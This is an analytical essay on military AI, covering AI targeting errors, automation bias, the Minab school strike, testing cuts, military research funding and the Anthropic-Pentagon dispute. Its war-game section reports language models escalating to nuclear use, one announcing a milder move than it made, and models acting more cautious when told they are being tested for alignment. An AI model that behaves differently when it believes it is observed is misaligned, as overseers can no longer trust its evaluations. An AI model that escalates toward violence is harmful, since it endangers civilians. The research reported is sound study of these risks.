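Enemy soldiers deliberately try to fool AI systems by putting out decoys, hiding engines under thermal covers and jamming radio signals. Once they find a disguise that works, they use it everywhere, so one weakness can cause hundreds of failures at once. An average error rate from a peacetime test is a poor guide to reliability under these conditions. Goussac and Boulanin note that in Ukraine, countermeasures can wipe out the advantage from a new AI system within months.

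Good military data and realistic trials are scarce. A system that fails 3 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 trials in a row. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure. For a rate of 0.1 percent, they need almost 3,000.

Updates can make test results obsolete. Some suppliers now sell AI as a service and keep changing the model, usually through a cloud platform. A retrained image-recognition model might get better at finding tanks but worse at telling them from ambulances. The army then has to retest the model or use an untested version.

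### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose software screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets. It flags 90 percent of the targets and 5 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 targets and 495 of the 9,900 other people, so only about 15 percent of the people it flags are targets.

The software classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly, so the manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate, even though software that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate.

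A laboratory test can hide the problem. If the testers use 500 targets and 500 other people, the same software produces 450 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so about 95 percent of its flags are right. That share is lower in the real population because targets are much rarer there than in the test.

Even if better software cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, it would still flag 99 people wrongly and only 90 correctly. The software is useful even at the 5 percent rate, because it narrows 10,000 people down to 585, whom an analyst can investigate. The danger is that someone treats the list as the result of an investigation.

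### Automation bias and the human check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives an example from 2003, when American Patriot air defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people. The system's automated tracking and its method of telling friend from foe had failed, and established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

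Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow such advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer and some or all of the aircraft's features obscured.

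In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and randomly varied whether the advice was right. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

The task was hard, and people got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. When they received advice, they changed their answer 23 percent of the time. After advice from the AI, those who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points.

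The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was highest, at 25 percent, for people with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an officer more trusting of its advice. The 16 percent figure is the least certain, because it comes from a fitted curve and few participants scored near the top of the scale.

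Switching is also not always automation bias, since it is sensible to change a wrong answer after good advice. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Trained operators might do better, or they might get used to a system that is usually right and stop checking it.

In the screening example, suppose a reviewer catches four out of five wrong flags and never rejects a real target. Even with such an impressive reviewer, 99 wrong flags would remain beside the 90 correct ones. Reviewing all 585 flags would take just over an hour and a half at ten seconds each, or almost 100 hours at ten minutes each.

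Human review helps most when the reviewer has information the software lacked, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone near the site. A reviewer who looks at the same outdated database will probably make the same mistake as the software. People can also notice things the software wasn't built to find, such as a playground beside a warehouse. Reviewers need enough time to look and permission to reject the software's recommendation.

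### What is known about Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

According to Goussac and Boulanin, Israel relied extensively on AI to plan and conduct operations in its war with Hamas in Gaza. They cite an April 2024 *Guardian* report whose headline claimed that Israel used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets. This figure comes from the press, not an official count, and doesn't show how many of the targets Israel attacked or how many were misidentified. If one in ten was wrong, 3,700 targets would have been misidentified.

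Ukraine was short of tanks and artillery, so it turned to cheap drones, but Russia jammed the signals they needed. Ukraine responded with drones that use AI to carry out part of an attack by themselves. Some Russian drones can do this too. Ukrainian military units can buy directly from a catalogue of over 1,000 products through Brave1, a state programme set up in 2023. There is no public record of how often the AI drones hit the wrong target.

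Officials have confirmed that AI helped with targeting in the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day and over 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity.

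The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These may not be the same as the 1,000 targets struck. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned in March that it was still unclear exactly how the military was using Maven.

On the first morning of the war, a strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab killed at least 175 people, many of them children, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. American investigators preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Futurism.

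According to later reporting, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. The Decoder, summarising the *Los Angeles Times*, writes that investigators identified two central failures: the military missed the analyst's note, and its computer systems didn't exchange information.

AI's role in the school bombing is still only alleged. Central Command declined to comment in March. Common Dreams reported that Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Officials told the *New York Times* that the bombing was ultimately human error, whatever the investigation found about AI. That explanation is convenient for the software's buyers and sellers, but it doesn't rule out a role for AI, because a person can make the final mistake after an earlier error by the software.

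Some sources claim much more than the evidence supports. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states as fact that algorithmic recommendations contributed to the attack. It is an entry in an AI incident database, its summary is labelled "AI generated", and the OECD warns readers not to treat the entry as its official view. Someone who saw only the title and the OECD's name could easily mistake it for an official finding.

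The school might have been on an old target list that Maven only displayed or ranked, Maven might have proposed it as a target using the outdated data, or officers might have prepared the strike without AI. Maven's records could help show which of these happened if investigators published them.

### Does AI make war more precise?

Supporters of military AI reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. Analysts get tired, overlook notes and work from old maps. Software can compare thousands of reports and images quickly, and Chatham House accepts that AI could improve awareness of a situation and lead to better-informed decisions.

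The Minab strike partly supports this argument. If the military's databases had been connected, software might have compared the target list with newer satellite images and flagged that the building had changed. Hudson points out that the school had a public website and was visible from space. A fairly simple program that only checked for schools and hospitals near proposed targets might have been more useful than one that proposed targets faster.

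An experiment by Horowitz and Kahn also provides some evidence that advice from an algorithm can help people who know when to take it, at least when they are identifying aircraft in a survey. They looked at participants who had done badly during practice and then changed an answer after receiving the advice. Among those who knew little about AI, about half of the changes corrected a wrong answer, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those who knew the most about AI, nearly 70 percent of the changes were corrections.

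Evidence from actual wars is much weaker. To show that AI reduces civilian harm, researchers would have to compare civilian deaths from similar strikes planned with and without it. No public data allows this comparison for Gaza, Ukraine or Iran. Armies that believe their software saves lives have a good reason to publish such data.

Lower error rates might not reduce the number of mistaken strikes, because faster targeting allows more strikes. If an army carries out 100 strikes with a 4 percent error rate, it hits four wrong targets. If AI halves the error rate but the army carries out 300 strikes, it hits six. Accurate missiles don't solve this problem, since a missile can land exactly on its coordinates and still destroy a school that was mistaken for a military target.

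In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Nilza Amaral of Chatham House worries that people may rely too much on the system even though a human makes the final decision. The faster pace of war also leaves less time to reflect. Commanders could use the time AI saves to check each target more carefully, but better software won't ensure that they do.

### Language models in war games

Faster decisions and bad advice could also make a crisis worse. Researchers have tried to study this risk through simulations. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, led invented countries in a simulated world that responded to their decisions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions remained more common than violent ones, but most models occasionally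 took violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' decisions changed with details of the scenario.

In February 2026, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) described a more elaborate experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced what they intended to do. They then simultaneously chose actions, which could differ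 from their announcements, from 30 options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war.

The table gives each model's wins against the other two, followed by the share of all its games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Tactical nuclear level or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
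| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It escalated little and lost to both rivals when there was no deadline, but when the game had a fixed end and defeat was approaching, it escalated sharply and won most of the time. Claude often announced one nuclear-level move and then made a stronger one. Gemini was the least predictable and the only model to choose full nuclear war deliberately.

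GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times through a random accident rather than by choice. The game included accidents that could make a move more aggressive but never milder, and these raised two already extreme choices to the maximum.

In over 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Threats also worked badly. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent backed down a quarter of the time.

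The most quoted result, that 95 percent of the games involved tactical nuclear use, may be an overstatement, because some of those games may have included threats but no nuclear explosion. Payne counts every move at or above the level of tactical use, and his scale ranks a threat of strategic nuclear attack above the actual use of a tactical weapon. In one game Claude chose such a threat and described the move as "staying below actual nuclear use".

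*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

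The two studies are more compatible than they seem. Jensen and colleagues measured single answers, while Payne's 95 percent refers to whole games with two players and about 16 turns. If each decision in such a game had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. Payne's models also had an opponent to beat, and in some scenarios they were told that an opportunity might not come again.

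Jensen and colleagues found that the models' answers to escalation questions were unstable. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of the time on average) than when they advised the United States (10 percent). The gap could reflect real differences in nuclear policy, so it isn't necessarily a bias.

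### From simulated choices to real advice

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (September 2026), Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, ten times each, with and without a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. With the sentence, the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing.

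The sentence also changed the models' apparent reasons. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support; not all of them gave more weight to civilian casualties. A model may therefore look more cautious when told it is in a safety test than it would be in an ordinary conversation with an officer.

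Language can have a similar effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game where launching guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Four other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every language and situation.

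Touchent also found that the instructions alone could change the result. When the country was already winning, Claude launched in 40 percent of English runs. The rate rose to 93 percent after he added an instruction to reason only in English. When he instead told Claude to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent, even though the question was still in English.

These experiments are poor predictors of how often a model would recommend war to a real government. Board games reward winning, and the moves have no real consequences. Multiple-choice questions leave out options such as asking an ally or waiting for better intelligence. Military systems add their own instructions, documents and tools, which could make the same model more or less cautious. Companies also replace models within months. As with the Russian General Staff's war games, much of the result depends on the designers' assumptions.

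The instability is harder to dismiss, because if one added sentence or a second attempt can change the advice, an officer who asks once can't know whether the answer reflects the situation or the wording. This would be a problem even if the model's advice were peaceful on average.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. But a model can still influence such a decision by summarising intelligence or drafting the list of options. A useful experiment would give some teams of officers a model and others none, put them all through the same crisis and compare their decisions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) takes a step in this direction by running models through simulations designed to train people, and notes that systematic comparisons with human decisions are still scarce.

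### What testing costs and who pays for it

Realistic testing is expensive because it takes so many trials. Suppose each trial destroys a drone that costs $50,000. The 299 trials needed to rule out a 1 percent failure rate would cost about $15 million. If the supplier updates the software every month and the army repeats the trials each time, the cost rises to about $180 million a year for one type of drone. Simulation is much cheaper, but it can only include the tricks its designers have thought of.

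The US Congress created an independent office to oversee such testing, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after a series of embarrassing weapons failures. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support, according to the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*.

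Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a news report that put the budget cut at 80 percent. If both figures are right, the office used to cost about $375 million a year. The expected saving is about 0.55 percent of the $54.6 billion the Pentagon requested for its drone group in 2027.

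He argued that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Former defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the cuts might speed things up but risked losing independent oversight. The office was monitoring over 230 weapons systems at the time, according to CBS News, or about five for each person who would remain. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that it later dropped 99 programmes from its oversight list.

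A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts and that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

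These figures cover all major weapons, not just AI, and the armed services have their own test organisations. But software that changes every month needs continual testing, so a permanent cut in staff is a particular problem for AI. In another report, GAO made 13 recommendations on testing, including repeated trials and earlier involvement of testers and users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

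### What buyers should ask for

Goussac and Boulanin argue that governments have the most influence before they sign a contract. They want buyers to ask whether a task needs AI at all, and to write clear, testable requirements before inviting offers. The wording of these requirements matters, as in South Korea, where failed border tests led legislators to demand new ones.

They also want governments to publish specific requirements for suppliers, replacing general promises of "reliable" AI with acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, test procedures and lists of required documents. Contracts should state what the supplier has to prove and who is responsible for particular failures. Buyers also need enough in-house expertise to test a supplier's claims, the kind of capacity the American test office has lost.

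An error rate in a contract can still mislead. The screening software described earlier would satisfy a requirement to flag no more than 5 percent of innocent people, even though 85 percent of its flags would be wrong. A better requirement would also set a minimum share of correct flags in a population like the one the army plans to screen. The supplier would then have to find out how rare the targets are.

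Contracts should also cover updates. An army could require each new version to pass the earlier tests before any unit receives it, and keep the right to go back to the old version. Retesting takes time. An army in peacetime can usually wait, but a Ukrainian unit whose drones have just stopped working because of a new Russian jammer may sensibly accept a lightly tested fix.

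## What military funding does to research and researchers

Honest tests depend on people who can study awkward questions and report bad results. Military funding can influence which questions researchers study, limit what they may publish and who can check the results, and affect who controls the finished system. These effects don't always occur together. A university team with an army grant may be free to publish everything but have no say in what the army does with the team's software.

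### How much research the military pays for

In the decade after the Second World War, the Pentagon became the biggest patron of American science, according to the historian Stuart Leslie, quoted in Responsible Statecraft. Health agencies now fund far more university research, but the Pentagon still leads in funding for computing. The table combines official university figures with a count of AI grants.

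| Measure | Total | Military share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money for university computing research, 2024 | $2.60 billion | 44% |
| Money from all sources for university computing research, 2024 | $3.96 billion | 29% |
| Federal AI grants, January 2017 to May 2023 | 19,459 grants | Navy alone 12% |
| AI papers | – | No figure |

The federal figures come from *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* and the wider total from *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, both published by NCSES, the US government's science statistics office. The figures cover all of computing, not just AI, and depend on how universities classify their projects. Berkeley reported only $19,000 of Pentagon money for computing, probably because it classifies such work as engineering. In electrical engineering, the Pentagon's share of federal money was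 60 percent.

Johns Hopkins and Georgia Tech received more than a third of the Pentagon's computing money, according to NCSES. Both run large applied laboratories for defence work, so the average overstates how much a typical computer science department depends on the Pentagon.

*Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023) counted about 8,800 AI grants from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, and about 2,300 from the Navy. AI made up roughly a quarter of the grants from the Navy, the Army and the Air Force, compared with 13 percent of the foundation's. The study gives no total for all defence agencies, and the number of grants doesn't show how large they were.

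There is no reliable figure for the share of AI papers with military funding. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examined 100 highly cited machine learning papers and found that the share with ties to companies had nearly doubled in ten years, to 79 percent. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares papers with industry funding, other funding and none, so a Navy grant falls in the same category as one from a cancer charity. Counting authors who work for the military would not solve the problem, because a paper from Pentagon-funded research may have no Pentagon author, as CSET's *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations* points out.

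### Which questions researchers study

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, collected 7,187 documents in which the Pentagon invited research proposals between 2007 and 2023, sorted them with software and read a selection closely. In many of the calls they quote, the Pentagon asks for basic research but still steers applicants towards military uses. In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which supports university scientists, it asks for "blue sky" work with no product in mind, but also wants that work to relate to long-term national security needs and to train students for the defence workforce. In a call for research on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, the Army suggests using it to help aim artillery.

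The fellowship's neuroscience topics also changed. In 2016 the section covered ways to help soldiers cope with lack of sleep and too much data, and brain-machine interfaces that could help people recover from brain injuries. In later years officials wanted brain research to inspire new kinds of AI, and they wanted interfaces to connect soldiers with AI systems, so a scientist hoping to help injured patients had less reason to apply.

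Universities influence the Pentagon as well. New techniques appeared in its calls for research proposals soon after they became popular with academics. As late as 2018, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and several calls barred it from proposals, but a few years later it was a favourite topic.

Widder and colleagues also describe a habit they call "one small problem", in which officials praise a technique, name one remaining obstacle and use it to justify another round of research. But civilian scientists ask for money in much the same way, so the habit alone doesn't show military influence.

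The study covers invitations to apply for grants, not the grants that followed. An applicant can add a paragraph about soldiers to a proposal and then do the research she had already planned. Measuring how defence funding changes research topics would require comparing researchers who narrowly won a defence grant with those who narrowly missed one.

### What they may publish and who can check it

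Military-funded research isn't always secret. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to Widder and colleagues, but by default it lets researchers publish their results. The university allows restricted work in separate "semi-autonomous" units, and in ordinary departments by exception.

The university defines non-weapons research broadly. Its computer science school's account of the debate puts Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, in that category because the university put no weapons on it. By that standard, much weapons research would count as non-weapons research.

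Nobody knows how much publication the restrictions prevent, because there is no way to count the papers researchers never wrote or the details they left out. Universities could at least report how many of their contracts give a funder the right to review or block a paper.

Other scientists also need to be able to check published results. If a team publishes the design of a target recogniser but keeps its thermal images secret, outsiders cannot repeat the test. CSET found that about 31 percent of papers by Pentagon-affiliated authors had a co-author from outside the Pentagon, usually an academic. These co-authors can catch mistakes, but they are not independent checkers because they took part in the work.

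### What secrecy hides

The Pentagon requested $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" in 2027, more than twice what it spent on all university computing research in 2024. It explained the purpose of that money in one vague sentence, but gave a full paragraph to the much cheaper pilot projects listed alongside.

The public can therefore learn the name, the amount and the budget account, but outside scientists can't tell whether the money is for missiles, cyberattacks or intelligence, let alone whether the technique works. They can't warn the department about a known flaw in a method if they don't know the department is using it.

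Legislators on the defence committees can read secret budget documents and question officials behind closed doors, with the help of aides who have security clearances. They can then cut the money or attach conditions. But they can't repeat what they learned in a public debate or show the plans to an expert without a clearance. Most other legislators have to trust the committees.

Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who knows which images an image-recognition system was trained on can design better decoys, and one who knows a drone's radio frequencies can jam them. Training data may also reveal where a spy satellite was pointed or whose phone an agency tapped. A weakness in software can affect every copy, so leaking one test report could do more damage than leaking the plans of a single tank.

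These reasons apply much less to general purposes than to details. The department published a five-part breakdown of its drone request without revealing how any drone works, and it could do the same for the $2.4 billion. Complete silence also seems inconsistent with the word "deterrence", though a government can give warnings in private.

Officials can also avoid scrutiny without classifying anything. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian to recommend future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued, arguing that federal law requires open meetings and balanced membership. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that on 23 November a judge called the panel's work "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its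 records. She has not yet decided whether the panel broke the law. MITRE, the non-profit corporation that runs the project, says participants gain no advantage in winning contracts.

### Disputes over taking part

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened an AI research centre with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. More than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He made that promise, and the researchers ended the boycott within days, although the centre stayed open.

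The boycott took little effort or time, and it worked because KAIST needed foreign partners and the demand was narrow. But KAIST's promise of "meaningful" control did not include inspections, and the term can mean many things. KAIST's new hub for Army AI agents will test whether the promise holds.

Google had a similar dispute that year over Project Maven, in which it was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that pledge, and two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. The Pentagon now uses Google's models.

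Maven continued without Google. The Pentagon requested $250.1 million for it in the 2021 budget, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), and it has since grown into the Maven Smart System. The protest changed one company's policy for less than seven years. It may have delayed Maven, but the public record doesn't show by how much.

Japanese scientists have a long tradition of refusing to do military research. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, declared in 1950 and 1967 that scientists should not do research for war. In 2015 the defence ministry began offering grants for basic research that universities could publish, and within two years the budget rose from 300 million to 11 billion yen. The council could not forbid researchers to apply, but in 2017 it reaffirmed its earlier statements, criticised the government's influence over the projects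 and asked universities to review applications.

University applications had already dropped from 58 in the first year to 23 in the second, before the council's statement. They fell to 12 by 2018 but later recovered. In 2022 the council's president wrote that nobody can neatly separate dual-use research from other research, and many took this as a softer position. In 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the council into a corporation outside the government. Supporters said this would make it more independent, while critics feared the opposite.

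In Germany, the University of Bremen adopted a civil clause in 1986, committing itself to peaceful research, and dozens of universities have followed. The clauses range from firm rules to statements of intent, and they are in tension with the constitutional freedom of research, which protects professors who want to work on defence. Bavaria banned such clauses in 2024. It is hard to tell whether civil clauses change what researchers study, because those who dislike weapons work may prefer universities that have them.

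### Who controls the finished system

A university usually loses control of its software once the army has a copy, but a company that runs its own model can keep some control through its contract and the model's design. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about whether Anthropic may keep such control.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's court petition. According to the petition, the Pentagon began using the company's Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted on having them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The talks failed, and in March 2026 Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply chain risk.

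Governments usually keep that label for suppliers with ties to a foreign adversary, and Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive it. Defence contractors must now certify that they don't use Anthropic's models in their military work, though they may use them elsewhere, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

Hegseth relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's speech and found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

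The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said that only the company's actions matter under this law. Because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing authorised work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

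On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach any contractor. The Trump administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) said the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The Pentagon's ban remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

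The Pentagon has a point that a commander can't rely on software that may refuse a lawful order during an operation. *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, calls a model that is too restricted for combat a liability. This is a good reason to end a contract but a weaker reason to label the supplier a risk. The label does have some basis, because if a contractor built Claude into a weapon, the weapon would have the same restrictions.

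The dispute also gives other companies a reason to avoid setting limits, or to set them quietly. A university researcher with a single grant has far less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

### The case for refusing the money

Researchers who turn down military money often reason like this:

- The army will probably use the result to do serious wrong, such as fighting an unjust war or killing civilians unlawfully.
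- The researcher can foresee this.
- Her work makes a real contribution to it.
- Nobody should knowingly contribute to a serious wrong without a stronger reason on the other side.

Few people would reject the general principle about contributing to wrongs. Most of the disagreement is over the prediction about the army, and it varies by country and by war. Pacifists think the prediction is nearly always true, whereas someone whose city is under attack may think the opposite.

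Widder and colleagues focus on what researchers can foresee. They argue that the label "basic research" gives scientists "moral wiggle room" because it lets them avoid thinking about uses that the funder has described in the funding call. This argument is convincing for the artillery example, but less so for a mathematician whose theorem might help an army, among many other users, in 20 years.

### The case for taking it

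According to the replaceability argument, a researcher who refuses military funding achieves nothing, because someone equally good will take the grant and the army will get the same system. Project Maven, which continued after Google withdrew, supports this. But a replacement may be slower or less skilled, and people with rare abilities are hard to replace. The argument also justifies too much, since a guard at a secret prison could use it to excuse his work. And if many people refuse together, as the KAIST boycotters did, there are fewer replacements.

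Other researchers hope to influence the military from within. To do so, they have to learn about bad decisions in time, object to them, and have superiors who will listen or who can't do without them. Anthropic's experience is mixed evidence for this approach. The company's two limits applied for a time, and it couldn't have negotiated them if it had refused all military work. But it lost that influence once the Pentagon decided it could manage without Claude. Insiders may also come to accept things they would once have opposed.

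The strongest argument for taking part in military AI research is the duty to defend a democracy. A free country may defend itself, it may need AI to do so, and people with the right skills shouldn't leave all the danger to soldiers. For Ukrainian engineers this is a practical question. But a democracy can fight an unjust war, so the duty covers only projects that serve its defence. Secrecy can make it impossible for a researcher to judge whether a project does, and the duty is weaker if she has to take that on trust. The duty also doesn't require everyone to build weapons, since people can support a country's defence through medicine, civil protection or taxes.

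### The mine-clearing robot

Suppose a defence ministry offers a researcher three years of funding for robots that clear mines. The robots' navigation software, which works without satellite signals, would also work in attack drones.

A researcher who knows before she signs that her software will steer drones can't call the work basic research. It matters little that the software doesn't choose targets, since a drone that gets lost can't hit anything. She would be contributing to what the drones do, so the case for refusing depends on how the army is likely to use them. The case is weak if the army is defending the country against an invasion, and strong if it is the invader or regularly attacks civilians.

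Being replaceable gives her a weaker reason to accept than she might hope. If another laboratory could deliver the same software a year later, her acceptance would bring both the drones and the mine-clearing robots forward by only a year. She can't claim full credit for the lives the robots save while saying that the drones would have come anyway.

A researcher who wants influence over a military project has to get it in writing before she starts. She could ask for the right to publish, separate versions of the software, and the right to leave if the project changes. If her work helps clear mines, publishing it would let mine-clearing charities all over the world use it, but it would also give the software to every army, including the enemy's.

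The duty to defend her country could favour either answer, so she should ask the ministry to pay for the mine-clearing robots alone. This may be technically feasible, because a robot moves slowly over every square metre of a field while a drone flies fast to a single point, so the two may share little beyond the software that builds a map from camera images. If the ministry agrees, she can take the money with few worries, though it may still reuse the mapping software. If it insists on the drone version, the drones are a large part of what it is buying, and she should accept only if she would be willing to work on attack drones for that army in that war.

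### Could a state use military AI against its own citizens?

Some critics worry more about governments using military AI at home than in foreign wars. A ruler who wants to break the constitution usually needs thousands of people to help, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Autonomous weapons would have carried out the attack unless someone had designed them not to.

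Surveillance also takes fewer people with AI. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people, or one for every 180. With software that transcribes calls and searches messages, a far smaller staff could do much of the same work. The opposition, the courts and the press would also find it harder to detect what the government was doing, or to respond in time, if the government alone had the most capable AI.

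Military AI still needs people to run it. Technicians maintain drones and engineers run data centres, and any of them could go on strike or leak documents. But a few hundred loyal specialists are easier to find than tens of thousands of obedient soldiers. Relying on people was never a perfect safeguard either, since many armies have fired on their own people when ordered to.

Exclusive state control also looks unlikely for now, because private companies own the leading American models. The Pentagon's planned computing centres, which are meant to support a "strategic training core", could change that if Congress funded them. Power could instead gather in a few suppliers, and a private monopoly on the army's software would be no safer than a state one. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* finds that Palantir and Anduril have increased their share of defence revenue faster than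 most comparable contractors.

Supporters of military AI add that a democracy without it might fall to a foreign dictatorship, and its citizens would lose their rights anyway. That is a serious argument for having the technology, but it doesn't show that a president should be able to use it at home without anyone else knowing.

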